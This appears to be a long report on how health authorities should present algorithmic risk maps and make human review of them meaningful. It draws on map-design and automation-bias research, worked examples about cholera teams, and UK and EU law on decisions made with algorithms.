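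The problem is not limited to fires. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) showed 2,549 people 34 displays of the same COVID-19 deaths. The choice of display changed how much risk people perceived, and cumulative totals, which can only rise, consistently made the risk seem higher.

Mapmakers also choose whether to merge several hazards into one category. In *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* (2021), Thompson Clive, Lindsay and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 81 people near Mount Taranaki, a volcano in New Zealand, as they read maps of a hypothetical eruption. The researchers met these residents and visitors in libraries, a museum and visitor centres, according to *Building a Better Hazard Map*, a report by Lindsay, Thompson and colleagues to the study's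 funder. Sixty participants saw a separate outline for each hazard, such as falling ash or mudflows, and 21 saw the hazards merged into high, medium and low zones.

People whose maps showed merged zones perceived a greater threat, looked at the map less and made more cautious decisions under pressure. Those whose maps showed separate outlines went back to the legend more often. The merged group was small, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Thompson Clive and colleagues suggest that merged zones may help catch people's attention early in a crisis, and separate outlines may work better once people face decisions that need detail.

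A cholera map could follow the same plan. A programme manager who sees only a "high risk" colour knows that a district is a concern, but not whether to send chlorine, vaccine or a doctor. She needs separate layers for recent cases, water quality and distance to a clinic. Adding a summary won't necessarily make people ignore this detail. In *The Worst Weather In America* (2026), a study of mountain weather forecasts, adding simple icons did not consistently make people use the detailed forecast less, though the researchers had given them incentives to pay attention.

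Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, so an authority can't assume that its managers would react the same way, though some evidence suggests they might. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) cites an experiment on shutting off electricity during dangerous conditions, in which different displays of uncertainty had similar effects on experienced grid operators and on other people, although the operators were much less willing to take risks overall. A volcano survey by Mary Anne Thompson and colleagues, which the Geological Society describes as covering 78 stakeholders and 32 scientists, included decision-makers. Map design also influenced how they interpreted the map, and they estimated the hazard more precisely from contour-style maps than from maps with separate classes or gradual shading. If officials resemble these groups, map design probably affects them in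 the same direction as it affects the public, but the size of the effect is less likely to be the same.

### Should the map show its uncertainty?

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested how showing uncertainty affects trust in a map. Each of 161 people in the United States saw six maps of US states, on topics such as crime and binge drinking, with a circle on each state representing its value. The circles were crisp for 82 participants and blurred for the other 79, with more blur meaning greater uncertainty. Participants rated each map from 1 to 7 on twelve adjectives, including "accurate", "reliable" and "honest".

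The blurred maps had 63% lower odds of a higher trust rating (odds ratio 0.37). A reader with a 50% chance of rating a crisp map above a given score would have about a 27% chance of rating a blurred one above it. Ratings for "accurate", "correct" and "error-free" fell most, while those for "fair" and "honest" did not change significantly. Readers seem to have doubted the data more than the person who drew the map.

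Trust also fell as the blur increased. Compared with maps on which most states had low uncertainty, the odds ratio was 0.47 for moderate uncertainty and 0.32 for high. Srivastava and colleagues go too far in calling maps with mostly low uncertainty "trust-neutral". These maps did not differ significantly from crisp ones, but the odds ratio was 0.61, and its p-value of 0.24 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.27 to 1.38. Even a little blur could therefore have reduced trust as much as the average for all the blurred maps.

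Arizona State University's article about the study, *The map that finds the truth and loses you* (2026), leaves out the result for low uncertainty. It suggests that communicators who want to maintain trust "may be better off not showing uncertainty at all".

But a health authority should want good decisions, and trust in a map helps with those only when the map is reliable. Readers are right to trust a map less when most of its values are highly uncertain. Trust fell steadily as uncertainty rose, as we would expect if readers were adjusting their trust to the quality of the data. Showing uncertainty can also improve decisions. Srivastava and colleagues describe research by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people who saw a range in a weather forecast took better precautions than people who saw a single number, and were no less willing to use the same kind of forecast again.

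The opposite worry is that officials will ignore a useful map. Srivastava's participants rated each map as a whole, so we can't tell from their answers whether they distrusted only the blurred states or the clear ones as well. A manager who loses faith in the whole map may go back to last year's case counts, and in the example with 100 districts her teams then reach 7 outbreaks instead of 12. Suppose stripes on the borderline districts prompt her to listen to the nurse and make the swap that brings the total to 13. If p is the chance that the stripes make her abandon the map, her teams will reach 13 − 6p outbreaks on average. Showing the uncertainty is worthwhile only if this is more than 12, which means p must be less than one in six.

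Hiding the map's uncertainty also makes a minister more likely to stop using the map after a false alarm, an effect that can't be measured in a single session.

The best compromise is to mark uncertainty only where it could change the decision. The experiment did not test a map like this. The researchers invented the levels of uncertainty and gave about 70% of the states on each map the same one, and they acknowledge that a mapmaker would rarely publish a map on which most values were highly uncertain. They also point to earlier research in which numbers such as margins of error guided readers better than labels such as "moderate". An authority should therefore try printing a range, such as "33%, plausibly 17% to 49%", before it tries blurring parts of the map.

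### Who placed District 14 under restrictions?

A press officer in a hurry could easily write "The system has placed District 14 under restrictions". The sentence is short, and it names nobody whom a resident could question. It also leaves out what the software estimated, how far the estimate could be wrong and what else anyone looked at. Here is an alternative for an invented case:

> Amina Yusuf, the health minister, has banned the sale of untreated water in District 14 until 5 July. A model estimates that the district has a 60% chance of a cholera outbreak this season. Last season, 8 of the 20 districts with the highest estimates had no outbreak. The minister also considered four suspected cases at the district hospital and tests that found faecal bacteria in 9 of 15 wells.

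A water seller can challenge specific points in this version, whereas with the first he could only complain about the system. He can ask for another test of his well, ask whether the clinic reports were right, or write to the minister that a month's ban is out of proportion.

The longer statement is better only if it is true. If the minister signed a list without looking at the well tests, the longer statement would be worse, because it would describe a judgement that nobody had made. She should confirm the reasons herself before the press office publishes them. If a pre-agreed trigger started the ban, the notice should give the date she adopted the rule and explain that the ban then began automatically. Where officials face threats, an authority might publish the official's job title without the name, as long as residents can still get an answer from whoever holds the job.

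### Three model texts

The texts below continue the invented case. The first is a label to print on the map itself, because people copy maps into slides without the accompanying report.

> This map shows a model's estimates of the chance of a cholera outbreak from June to September, not counts of cases. The 20 dark districts have the highest estimates. We stopped at 20 because we have 20 response teams. Striped districts are too close to the cutoff to rank with confidence. Dots mark districts where fewer than half the clinics reported. Last season, 12 of the 20 dark districts had outbreaks, and so did 8 of the other 80. The health minister decides where the teams go.

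The briefing note has to give the minister a real choice:

> Decision needed by Friday 5 June: whether to ban the sale of untreated water in District 14 for 28 days.
>
> The model estimates a 60% chance of a cholera outbreak there this season, with a plausible range of 45% to 75%. It uses clinic reports and rainfall but not water tests. Last season, 8 of the 20 districts it flagged had no outbreak.
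>
> In favour of a ban, 9 of 15 wells contained faecal bacteria on 1 June, and the hospital has four suspected cases. Against it, the first two laboratory tests for cholera were negative, and about 300 families live by selling water.
>
> You could ban sales, send chlorine and let sales continue, or wait for two more laboratory results on Tuesday. I recommend a ban, with free treated water for residents. The district health officer would wait for the results. If we ban sales and there is no cholera, the families lose a month's income for nothing. If we wait and there is cholera, it may spread for several more days.
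>
> Joseph Banda, cholera programme manager

The note opens with the decision because a minister who starts with the map may never read beyond it. The recommendation comes from Banda, who can explain it if she calls. He also reports that a colleague disagrees with him, which matters because even specialists can read the same forecast differently. In *The Worst Weather In America*, expert forecasters stationed on the summit of Mount Washington disagreed about how risky the weather was. Banda gives the chance as a number because words such as "likely" are unreliable. Lindsay and colleagues found that people in Taranaki understood "likely" very differently when they thought about an eruption.

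The public notice starts with what people have to do:

> From Monday 8 June to Sunday 5 July, nobody may sell untreated drinking water in District 14. You can collect free treated water from the hospital, the market and both secondary schools. Amina Yusuf, the health minister, made this decision on 5 June. Tests found faecal bacteria in 9 of 15 wells, and the hospital is treating four people who may have cholera. Two of them have tested negative, and we expect the other results on Tuesday. The minister also considered a computer-generated risk map, which puts the district's chance of an outbreak this season at about 60%. Last season, 8 of the 20 districts with the highest estimates had no outbreak. We will review the ban on 19 June and may end it early or extend it. You can call the district health office to give us information or ask for an earlier review. Anyone with severe watery diarrhoea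 should go to a clinic at once, wherever they live, because 8 of last season's 20 outbreaks were in districts that the map had not flagged.

The Taranaki study supports some of these choices. Participants spent more time on the map's "What to do" section when they had a task to do. They requested information about safe areas most often, so the notice tells residents where to find safe water. The notice gives a review date because, as Campbell notes, good crisis communication includes telling the public that information may change and how that could change plans. The last paragraph is meant to prevent omission errors by residents of pale districts, who might otherwise take the map as a reason to stay at home.

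Nobody has tested these texts. Before using similar ones, an authority could show drafts to a dozen managers and a dozen residents and ask each who made the decision, how likely an outbreak is and what would change the minister's mind. If several people say the computer made the decision, the draft has failed.

### "For decision support only"

Printing "for decision support only" under every map would be much less work, but none of the map experiments described here tested such a disclaimer, so they can't show whether it would make an official check a flag more carefully.

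The closest evidence suggests that a general caution in small print is unlikely to cancel the effect of a map's colours. Matzen's participants had a legend with the correct probabilities, and in the first experiment they also got a reminder to check it when the colours switched, but the darkness of the bands still affected their decisions. A general caution seems unlikely to do more than correct numbers beside the map did.

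A sentence about the map's reliability may work better than the label "For decision support only". The West Point cadets, for example, were less willing to follow an adviser whose testing was unfinished. The label gives no such reason for caution, since it is equally true of reliable and unreliable maps.

A disclaimer can also be false, as QCovid's was when the tool was used for the shielding list. Even a true disclaimer may do more to protect the authority or the supplier from blame than to change what anyone does.

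The one good use of the standard disclaimer is that a manager who wants to override the map can cite it to show that the authority never meant the list to be binding. But an instruction would give her the same permission and also something to do: "Read the district health officer's report before you act on a flag. Last season, 8 of 20 flags were followed by no outbreak. You may depart from this list." An authority could compare the two in a training exercise by giving each version to half the managers, planting a few errors in the map and counting how many each group catches.

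### A weather forecast for overdoses

*PROVIDENT*, a set of training slides by Krieger, Reichley and Basta for Rhode Island's outreach workers, introduces the overdose map as "like a weather forecast, but for overdose!" The slides show a computer turning data on temperature, humidity and wind into a forecast, then a computer turning data on past overdoses, housing and other local conditions into predictions for neighbourhoods.

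This is a good first explanation because people know that a forecast can be wrong, and that the forecaster doesn't decide whether they take an umbrella. The slides also explain that a dark neighbourhood on the map has a higher chance of an overdose, and they invite staff to fill in assessments for neighbourhoods with or without predictions. They state that some towns get no predictions because the project is research.

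However, the comparison with a weather forecast leaves out how neighbourhoods are flagged. A forecaster can predict a dry day for the whole state, but PROVIDENT flags the top 20% of neighbourhoods, as Gray and colleagues explain. If overdoses halved everywhere, the map would still flag about the same number of neighbourhoods. A flag therefore means that a neighbourhood ranks high compared with others, but a worker who thinks of it as a rain forecast may take it to mean that an overdose is about to happen there.

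People also learn how far to trust weather forecasts by checking them against the weather every day. PROVIDENT updates its predictions every six months, so its users get very little practice, and the slides give no error rates to make up for it. Its predictions are also harder to check than weather forecasts because acting on them can change the outcome. If outreach workers take naloxone to a marked neighbourhood and nobody dies there, the prediction may have been wrong or the workers may have saved someone.

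The slides also call the marked neighbourhoods "prioritized" by the tool or the model. Setting priorities is the outreach organisations' job, and the word makes an estimate sound like a choice that somebody has already made. "Higher estimated risk" would be more accurate. An improved version of the explanation could keep the comparison and add what it lacks:

> This map can be wrong. It always marks about one neighbourhood in five, even when overdoses are falling, and we update it only twice a year. More than half of overdose deaths may happen in places it doesn't mark. You know things about these streets that the model doesn't use, and you decide where to go.

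## What makes human review more than a formality?

The manager may be unable to tell which of a map's flags are wrong, even if the map is clearly labelled to show that she decides where the teams go. Many governments let agencies use algorithms on the condition that a person reviews the output, which assumes that the reviewer can spot the errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that this condition often gives people a false sense of security.

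### Green's case against human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people often can't do what the policies ask. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, summarises evidence that people follow algorithms too readily in some cases and reject them too readily in others, and that they are poor at judging how accurate an algorithm is. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it does better than the staff, then expects the same staff to notice its mistakes. Overseers also have many cases and a tight schedule, Green told the *Financial Times* (quoted in Ford School, 2025).

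The second flaw is that if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring a reviewer makes a bad tool look safe. An agency can adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to defend, and when the tool does harm, the supplier can point out that a person made the final decision. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that a human was in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites work by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that a human in the loop makes people use AI more but may make the decisions less accurate.

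Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. An agency must first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the tool without approval. A health authority would therefore have to show, before the first season, that its map is a suitable way to choose districts and that its managers catch enough of the errors, rather than just promise that somebody will check the map.

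Laux agrees with much of this but thinks the evidence will be easier to produce for some goals than for others. Everyone wants fewer deaths, so an authority can test whether managers who review a map reach more outbreaks. It can't test their fairness to remote districts in the same way, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Readers of a report full of test results could miss that disagreement.

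Other critics of oversight point out that it sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and argues that the law should require tests of oversight. Walter (2023) would use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and tries to identify what an effective overseer needs: enough knowledge of the system and the situation, the power to change the outcome, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. These sources answer the view that oversight never works, but Green does not go that far, and they support his demand for evidence.

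A better objection is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Better together* connects human oversight to fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy. A water seller who loses his income for a month is arguably owed someone who will listen to him and give reasons, even if she never improves a forecast. This seems right to me, but it only justifies having an official who answers to people. It doesn't show that she catches the map's mistakes, and an authority that can offer only accountability shouldn't claim that her review also catches errors.

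The first flaw Green describes is probably less serious for seasonal risk maps than for the hundreds of benefit claims that a caseworker might review. A manager who chooses 20 districts once a season has more time for each, and she can learn things that aren't in the model's data, such as which road has washed out. A map can be more accurate than she is on average and still be wrong about a district where she has a good source. But the second flaw he describes applies fully. Stanford's leaders had planned for people to review the vaccine list, and this didn't help the residents.

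The standard of proof is the part of his proposal that a health authority would find hardest to meet. A convincing experiment could need hundreds of programme managers, and a province may have only a dozen, so several authorities would have to share their results. Public approval also takes too long to get during an epidemic, so an authority would need to get it beforehand.

### Two officials and twenty flags

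Any such evidence should use over-reliance and under-reliance rates, because how often officials agree with the tool is an obvious but poor measure. Of the 20 flagged districts, 8 were flagged wrongly and 12 rightly. An official's over-reliance rate is the share of the 8 wrong flags she follows, and her under-reliance rate is the share of the 12 right flags she rejects. Suppose two officials review these flags. Each keeps the teams in the districts whose flags she accepts and sends the others to randomly chosen unflagged districts, where the chance of an outbreak is 10%.

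| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags accepted | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Wrong flags followed | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Over-reliance rate | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Right flags rejected | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 17% |
| Teams sent elsewhere | 1 | 7 |
| Expected outbreaks reached | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1 | 10 + 0.7 = 10.7 |

Official A's teams reach more outbreaks than Official B's, even though A looks like a rubber stamp and B looks like the careful reviewer a government would want.

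B is good at spotting bad flags. Five of the seven she rejected were wrong. If she had picked seven at random, she would have rejected about four real outbreaks instead of two, and her teams would have reached 8.5 in all. But she doesn't know where to send the teams she has freed. To match A, those seven teams would have to reach 2.1 outbreaks, so each district she picks would need about a 30% chance of an outbreak. With a few reliable phone calls from nurses, she could find such districts. Without those calls, an authority that trains its managers to defer less may reach fewer outbreaks.

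Official A's agreement rate of 95% doesn't show whether she read anything. A third official could also accept 19 flags but reject a correct one. She would have the same agreement rate as A, an over-reliance rate of 100%, and a worse result.

A procedure that sends a manager only the flagged districts for approval can't deal with omission errors, however seriously she takes the review. Suppose she rejects all 8 wrong flags and keeps all 12 right ones. If she sends the 8 spare teams out at random, they reach 0.8 outbreaks on average, for a total of 12.8. The other 7.2 outbreaks get no team because they are in districts she wasn't asked to review.

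Reliance rates can't be calculated until the season is over, because nobody knows before then which flags were wrong. Even then, a correct flag can look wrong if the team prevented the outbreak. One season also provides very few cases. If A follows 7 of 8 wrong flags, her long-run rate could plausibly be anything from 47% to nearly 100%. Someone other than A has to collect the results over several seasons. Laux separates "first-degree" overseers, whose judgement helps to produce the decision, from "second-degree" overseers, who check it afterwards. The manager is first-degree, and an auditor who calculates her reliance rates is second-degree.

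Adding a second reviewer can make results worse. Suppose two officials like B review the flags independently, and a team goes only where both agree. The over-reliance rate falls to 14%, but the under-reliance rate rises to 31%. If the spare teams still go out at random, the authority reaches about 9.4 outbreaks, fewer than with one B. Laux recommends collective decisions because people's biases can cancel out. Two reviewers help more if they bring different information, for example if one knows the data and the other knows the districts.

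### Professionals who oversaw a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with people who make similar decisions at work, though in hiring and lending rather than public health. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

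About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each applicant's gender and nationality affected the grade.

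The professionals followed the discriminatory model just as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. When a model graded the first applicant two points higher than the second, they chose the first only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion because most participants would have earned more by always following the model.

Yet this loose attention still changed whom professionals chose. Without a model, they favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men and chose against Italians. So an authority can't assume that a biased map is harmless because its managers often depart from it. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

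The experiment is a weaker test of whether people can spot bias, because it paid them to pick high performers. The generic model predicted performance better, with an accuracy of about 91% compared with 85% for the fair one, although the researchers didn't check either model on a separate set of applicants. A professional who corrected for the bias may have expected to lose money. In interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

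Laux attributes bad oversight to two causes, lack of competence and the wrong incentives. The professionals had plenty of information about the bias, so more training in how to detect it might not have changed much. A programme manager could be in the same position if her ministry judges her only on outbreaks reached. She may see that the map neglects the mountain districts and still leave it unchanged.

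### Making people look at the evidence

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* divides the bias into two kinds that need different remedies. In the weak kind, a person follows the tool without consulting evidence she could easily have read, as when a manager never opens the district officer's letter about the empty wards. In the strong kind, she knows of the contrary evidence and follows the tool anyway. For example, the manager might read the letter and believe it, but still send a team because the map is easier to defend. Improving the screen is unlikely to help in that case.

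One remedy for weak review is to have the manager judge before she sees the output. She can then compare her own view with the map, and has to notice where they differ. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Kahn's cadets always gave their own answer before any advice arrived, and they rarely followed wrong advice, but no group saw the advice first, so the order may not explain the result. Judging first could also make a manager who has ranked the districts by last year's cases refuse to change her ranking.

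Ranking 100 districts without the tool would take days. A quicker option is to ask each district health officer, before the map comes out, whether anything unusual is happening, and to ask the manager to name the five districts that worry her most. This takes an hour or two and, unlike a review of the flags, it can identify a district that the map does not flag.

Another approach is to interrupt people with a prompt. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) cites Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on "cognitive forcing functions", which are interface features that make users think before they accept advice. In their experiment, these features reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. This matters for a health authority because staff will look for ways around a screen they dislike.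 A general question such as "Have you considered other evidence?" soon becomes a box to tick, whereas "How many patients did the district hospital report this week?" is harder to answer without opening the report.

Explanations of a model's reasoning are less effective than their popularity suggests. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Very technical explanations, and sometimes very simple ones, could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. The professionals in Gaudeul's study had an explanation beside every recommendation, yet they followed the discriminatory model as readily as the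 fair one.

Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so their review may favour experiments that found it. They also left out conference papers, where much computing research appears, and took some studies from their own files. But their main positive finding makes sense: people are less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into checking. An earlier review they cite found that people were more likely to trust a system unduly when its output was harder to check.

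One test of an explanation on a risk map is whether it helps a manager catch a mistake. Suppose the software flags a district because a clerk entered its reports twice. The explanation "main factors: recent cases, rainfall" would look as convincing as it would for a real outbreak. The explanation "84 cases, from two reports of 42 received on the same day" would tell the manager less about how the model works, but it would let her find the mistake in seconds.

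General warnings are the weakest measure. The EU's AI Act expects companies that supply high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this approach doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The professionals in the Commission's experiment were warned about a specific fault, but the warning made no visible difference to how far they followed the model.

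### Training and planted errors

Official guidance usually recommends training. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) says that organisations should train and support the people who operate these systems. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits of training, and of showing confidence scores, as inconsistent. Laux reports that some researchers doubt that training can close the gap between people and the systems they oversee.

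Experience alone doesn't seem to teach people to disregard poor recommendations either. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment in which participants failed to learn this, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds with it. Walter cites an online experiment with a similar result, and it may well be the same experiment.

Training on known errors is more promising because it gives people something definite to look for. The online workers in Beck's study were much better at catching misprints than errors of understanding, so a course for programme managers should spend little time on absurd case counts. It should show them what a district looks like when the model has treated missing reports as zeros, and how to tell that district from one with no cholera. This is a reasonable inference from other fields, but an authority should check that the training works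 before relying on it.

Agencies can check whether human review is more than a formality by planting errors in a practice map. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* similarly recommends that agencies test whether users can detect a model's failures after repeated exposure. Planting errors also provides a larger sample. Eight wrong flags are too few to distinguish officials like A and B reliably, but with 20 planted ones, A would follow 17 or 18 and B 7 or 8, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

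As in the experiment proposed earlier, the practice map should come from a past season and include both missed outbreaks and wrong flags. It must also include correct flags, so that nobody can score perfectly by rejecting everything. An authority should repeat the test after managers have worked with the map for a year or two, because a good record may have made them less watchful by then.

A test with a planted error shows only whether an official can catch a mistake when she has the file and no minister is pressing her for a decision. If she does well in the test but later approves every flag in her actual work, the authority can rule out lack of skill as the cause.

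### Time and permission to disagree

Lack of time is the most obvious reason a skilled reviewer might stop reviewing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who must approve each decision end up rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and treats oversight as primarily a problem of organisation rather than screen design. Romeo and Conti also cite earlier research that links automation bias to overload.

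Before anyone signs a review procedure, it is worth calculating how much time the reviewer will have for each case. A manager with four free hours has 12 minutes for each of 20 flagged districts, which is enough to read a district report and make a phone call. If she has to review all 100 districts, she has less than two and a half minutes for each and will mostly be reading the map again. Her time is better spent where a check could change the decision, such as on districts near the cutoff or those where local staff disagree with the map.

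Giving a reviewer more time is of little use if she lacks the authority to act on what she finds, or if following the map still protects her from blame. She should be judged by what she knew on the day, whether or not she followed the map. If she had a good reason to move a team away from a flagged district, she shouldn't suffer because that district then had an outbreak. Following the map shouldn't excuse her if she ignored a clear letter from a district officer.

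The evidence for this measure comes mostly from interviews, such as those with the professionals who wouldn't challenge their employers. Still, it is hard to see how review could work without it, because a manager who can't safely disagree will agree no matter what she finds.

Permission to override can also let bias in. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair model partly to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred. A manager who can override freely might send teams to her home district. The professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An authority could name the acceptable grounds in advance, such as an error in the data, recent information the model lacks, or a road that no vehicle can use. It could then tell each manager at the end of the season how her overrides turned out.

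None of this helps the 80 unflagged districts unless somebody there can report a problem. Ji criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who operates the system and neglecting the people affected by it, who may need to question the decision themselves. For a risk map, these people are also a source of information. A nurse who can reach a manager by phone can correct an omission that nobody would find by reviewing the flags.

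The manager needs a team to send when the nurse calls, so an authority could keep two of its 20 teams in reserve. If the two lowest-ranked flagged districts each have about a 34% chance of an outbreak, leaving them without teams would miss about 0.7 outbreaks on average. Sending those teams to two districts reported by phone, each with a 70% chance, would reach 1.4 on average. The reserve is worth keeping as long as the districts reported by local staff have a better than 34% chance of an outbreak, which an authority can check from a few seasons of old phone logs.

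## Who is legally accountable for a decision made with a tool?

When a law gives an official the power to decide, she normally stays accountable for the decision whatever software she used. However, most of the newer rules on automated decisions protect identified people, such as loan applicants, so a map that ranks districts can fall outside them. Residents then have to rely mainly on administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers.

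### Powers that an official can't hand over

Suppose a law lets the health minister ban the sale of untreated water wherever she thinks it necessary. Two rules of UK administrative law limit how she decides. Under the rule against improper delegation, she may not hand the decision to someone else unless the law allows it. Her own civil servants may act in her name, but a software company may not. Under the rule against fettering her discretion, she may not bind herself to a fixed policy and refuse to consider whether a case is different.

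In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a short guide for the public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) apply both rules to algorithms. An official who follows a supplier's software without thinking risks improper delegation, and one who does the same with an in-house algorithm risks fettering. They write that such reliance "probably amounts to a breach".

*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), an English case from before decision-support software existed, shows how a court might reason. A company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but he refused permission because his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister didn't object. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A health minister would be in a similar position if they sent teams only to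 districts that a supplier's model had flagged.

In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry refused a grant because it didn't fund items costing less than £25 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. It accepted that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a precise rule, as long as it still listens to anyone with something new to say.

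On that reasoning, a minister can probably adopt a pre-agreed trigger if somebody can still consider a good reason to depart from it. A trigger with no exceptions is legally riskier, unless the legislation sets the threshold and leaves her no discretion to fetter. The trigger is therefore easier to defend in court, as well as safer, if a named person can halt it when the data are wrong.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. If other courts agreed, a dispatch list that software sends out by itself might not legally be a decision, and it might not bind the authority even if a district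 had relied on it.

Courts have had few chances to settle these points. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six countries and found that unfairness caused by automation bias had not been a major legal concern in any of them. They expect more litigation.

They recommend effectively barring people from interfering with a machine's output in the parts of a task that suit machines. This is sensible for adding up case counts, but if an authority applied it to a choice of districts that the law leaves to an official, it would fetter her discretion.

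### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. If the decision relies on health data, it also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

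In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for an authority to argue that a signature at the end of the process takes it outside Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

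The judges disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA could deny having made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

The judges therefore looked at what lenders did with the score and gave little weight to what SCHUFA called its product. But they set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong. A future court might also have to decide whether it matters that an official checked the evidence before accepting the software's output.

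### Decisions about places

Article 22 usually won't apply to a district map. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, lists a decision about an individual as the first condition for the article to apply. A model that uses rainfall and total case counts to estimate District 14's chance of an outbreak evaluates a place rather than a person. The water seller loses his income if the minister bans his trade, even though no software has evaluated him.

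This changes if an authority applies the district's category to identified people. If software refused a travel permit to everyone with a registered address in a dark district, each refusal would be an automated decision about a person. German credit law, which the CJEU quotes in its judgment, similarly bars lenders from using a score calculated exclusively from address data, though the referring court seriously doubted that the law is compatible with the GDPR. QCovid also scored identified patients, using their health records. It is arguable whether voluntary advice to stay at home and an earlier vaccine affect a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

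Administrative law has no such gap, since courts can review decisions about districts as well as about individuals. Equality law can apply too. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal for England and Wales found that South Wales Police had breached their duty to consider equality because they had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details as commercially confidential. The judges thought this might be understandable, but held that the police could not delegate the duty. A British health authority has the same duty when it chooses districts. If a supplier won't let it check how a model treats migrant neighbourhoods, it should think hard before buying the model.

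### Which public health tools are high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main duties on the suppliers and users of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires an authority that uses one to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority must also monitor the system and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

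Article 26 also requires the authority to keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months, as far as it controls them. That is short for a seasonal map, because the authority could delete the log of a 1 June list on 1 December, perhaps before anyone had complained about the list. The logs also record only what the software did, not an official's reasons. National archive laws may require the authority to keep more, and under the GDPR it must be able to demonstrate that it handled personal data lawfully.

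artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses. They include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public services such as healthcare, setting priorities for the dispatch of emergency services, and assessing the health risk posed by someone who enters a country. Outbreak forecasts are not on the list.

The closest guidance is in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of examples. Systems that identify flood-prone regions or model how a wildfire might spread are outside the list. A wildfire system that also clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though it "does not replace human decision-making but supports staff". By analogy, public health tools might divide like this:

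| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Map that shades districts by outbreak risk | Probably not | Resembles the flood and wildfire forecasts |
| Same map, with a recommended destination for each response team | Yes, if the teams count as emergency first response | Resembles the wildfire dispatch system |
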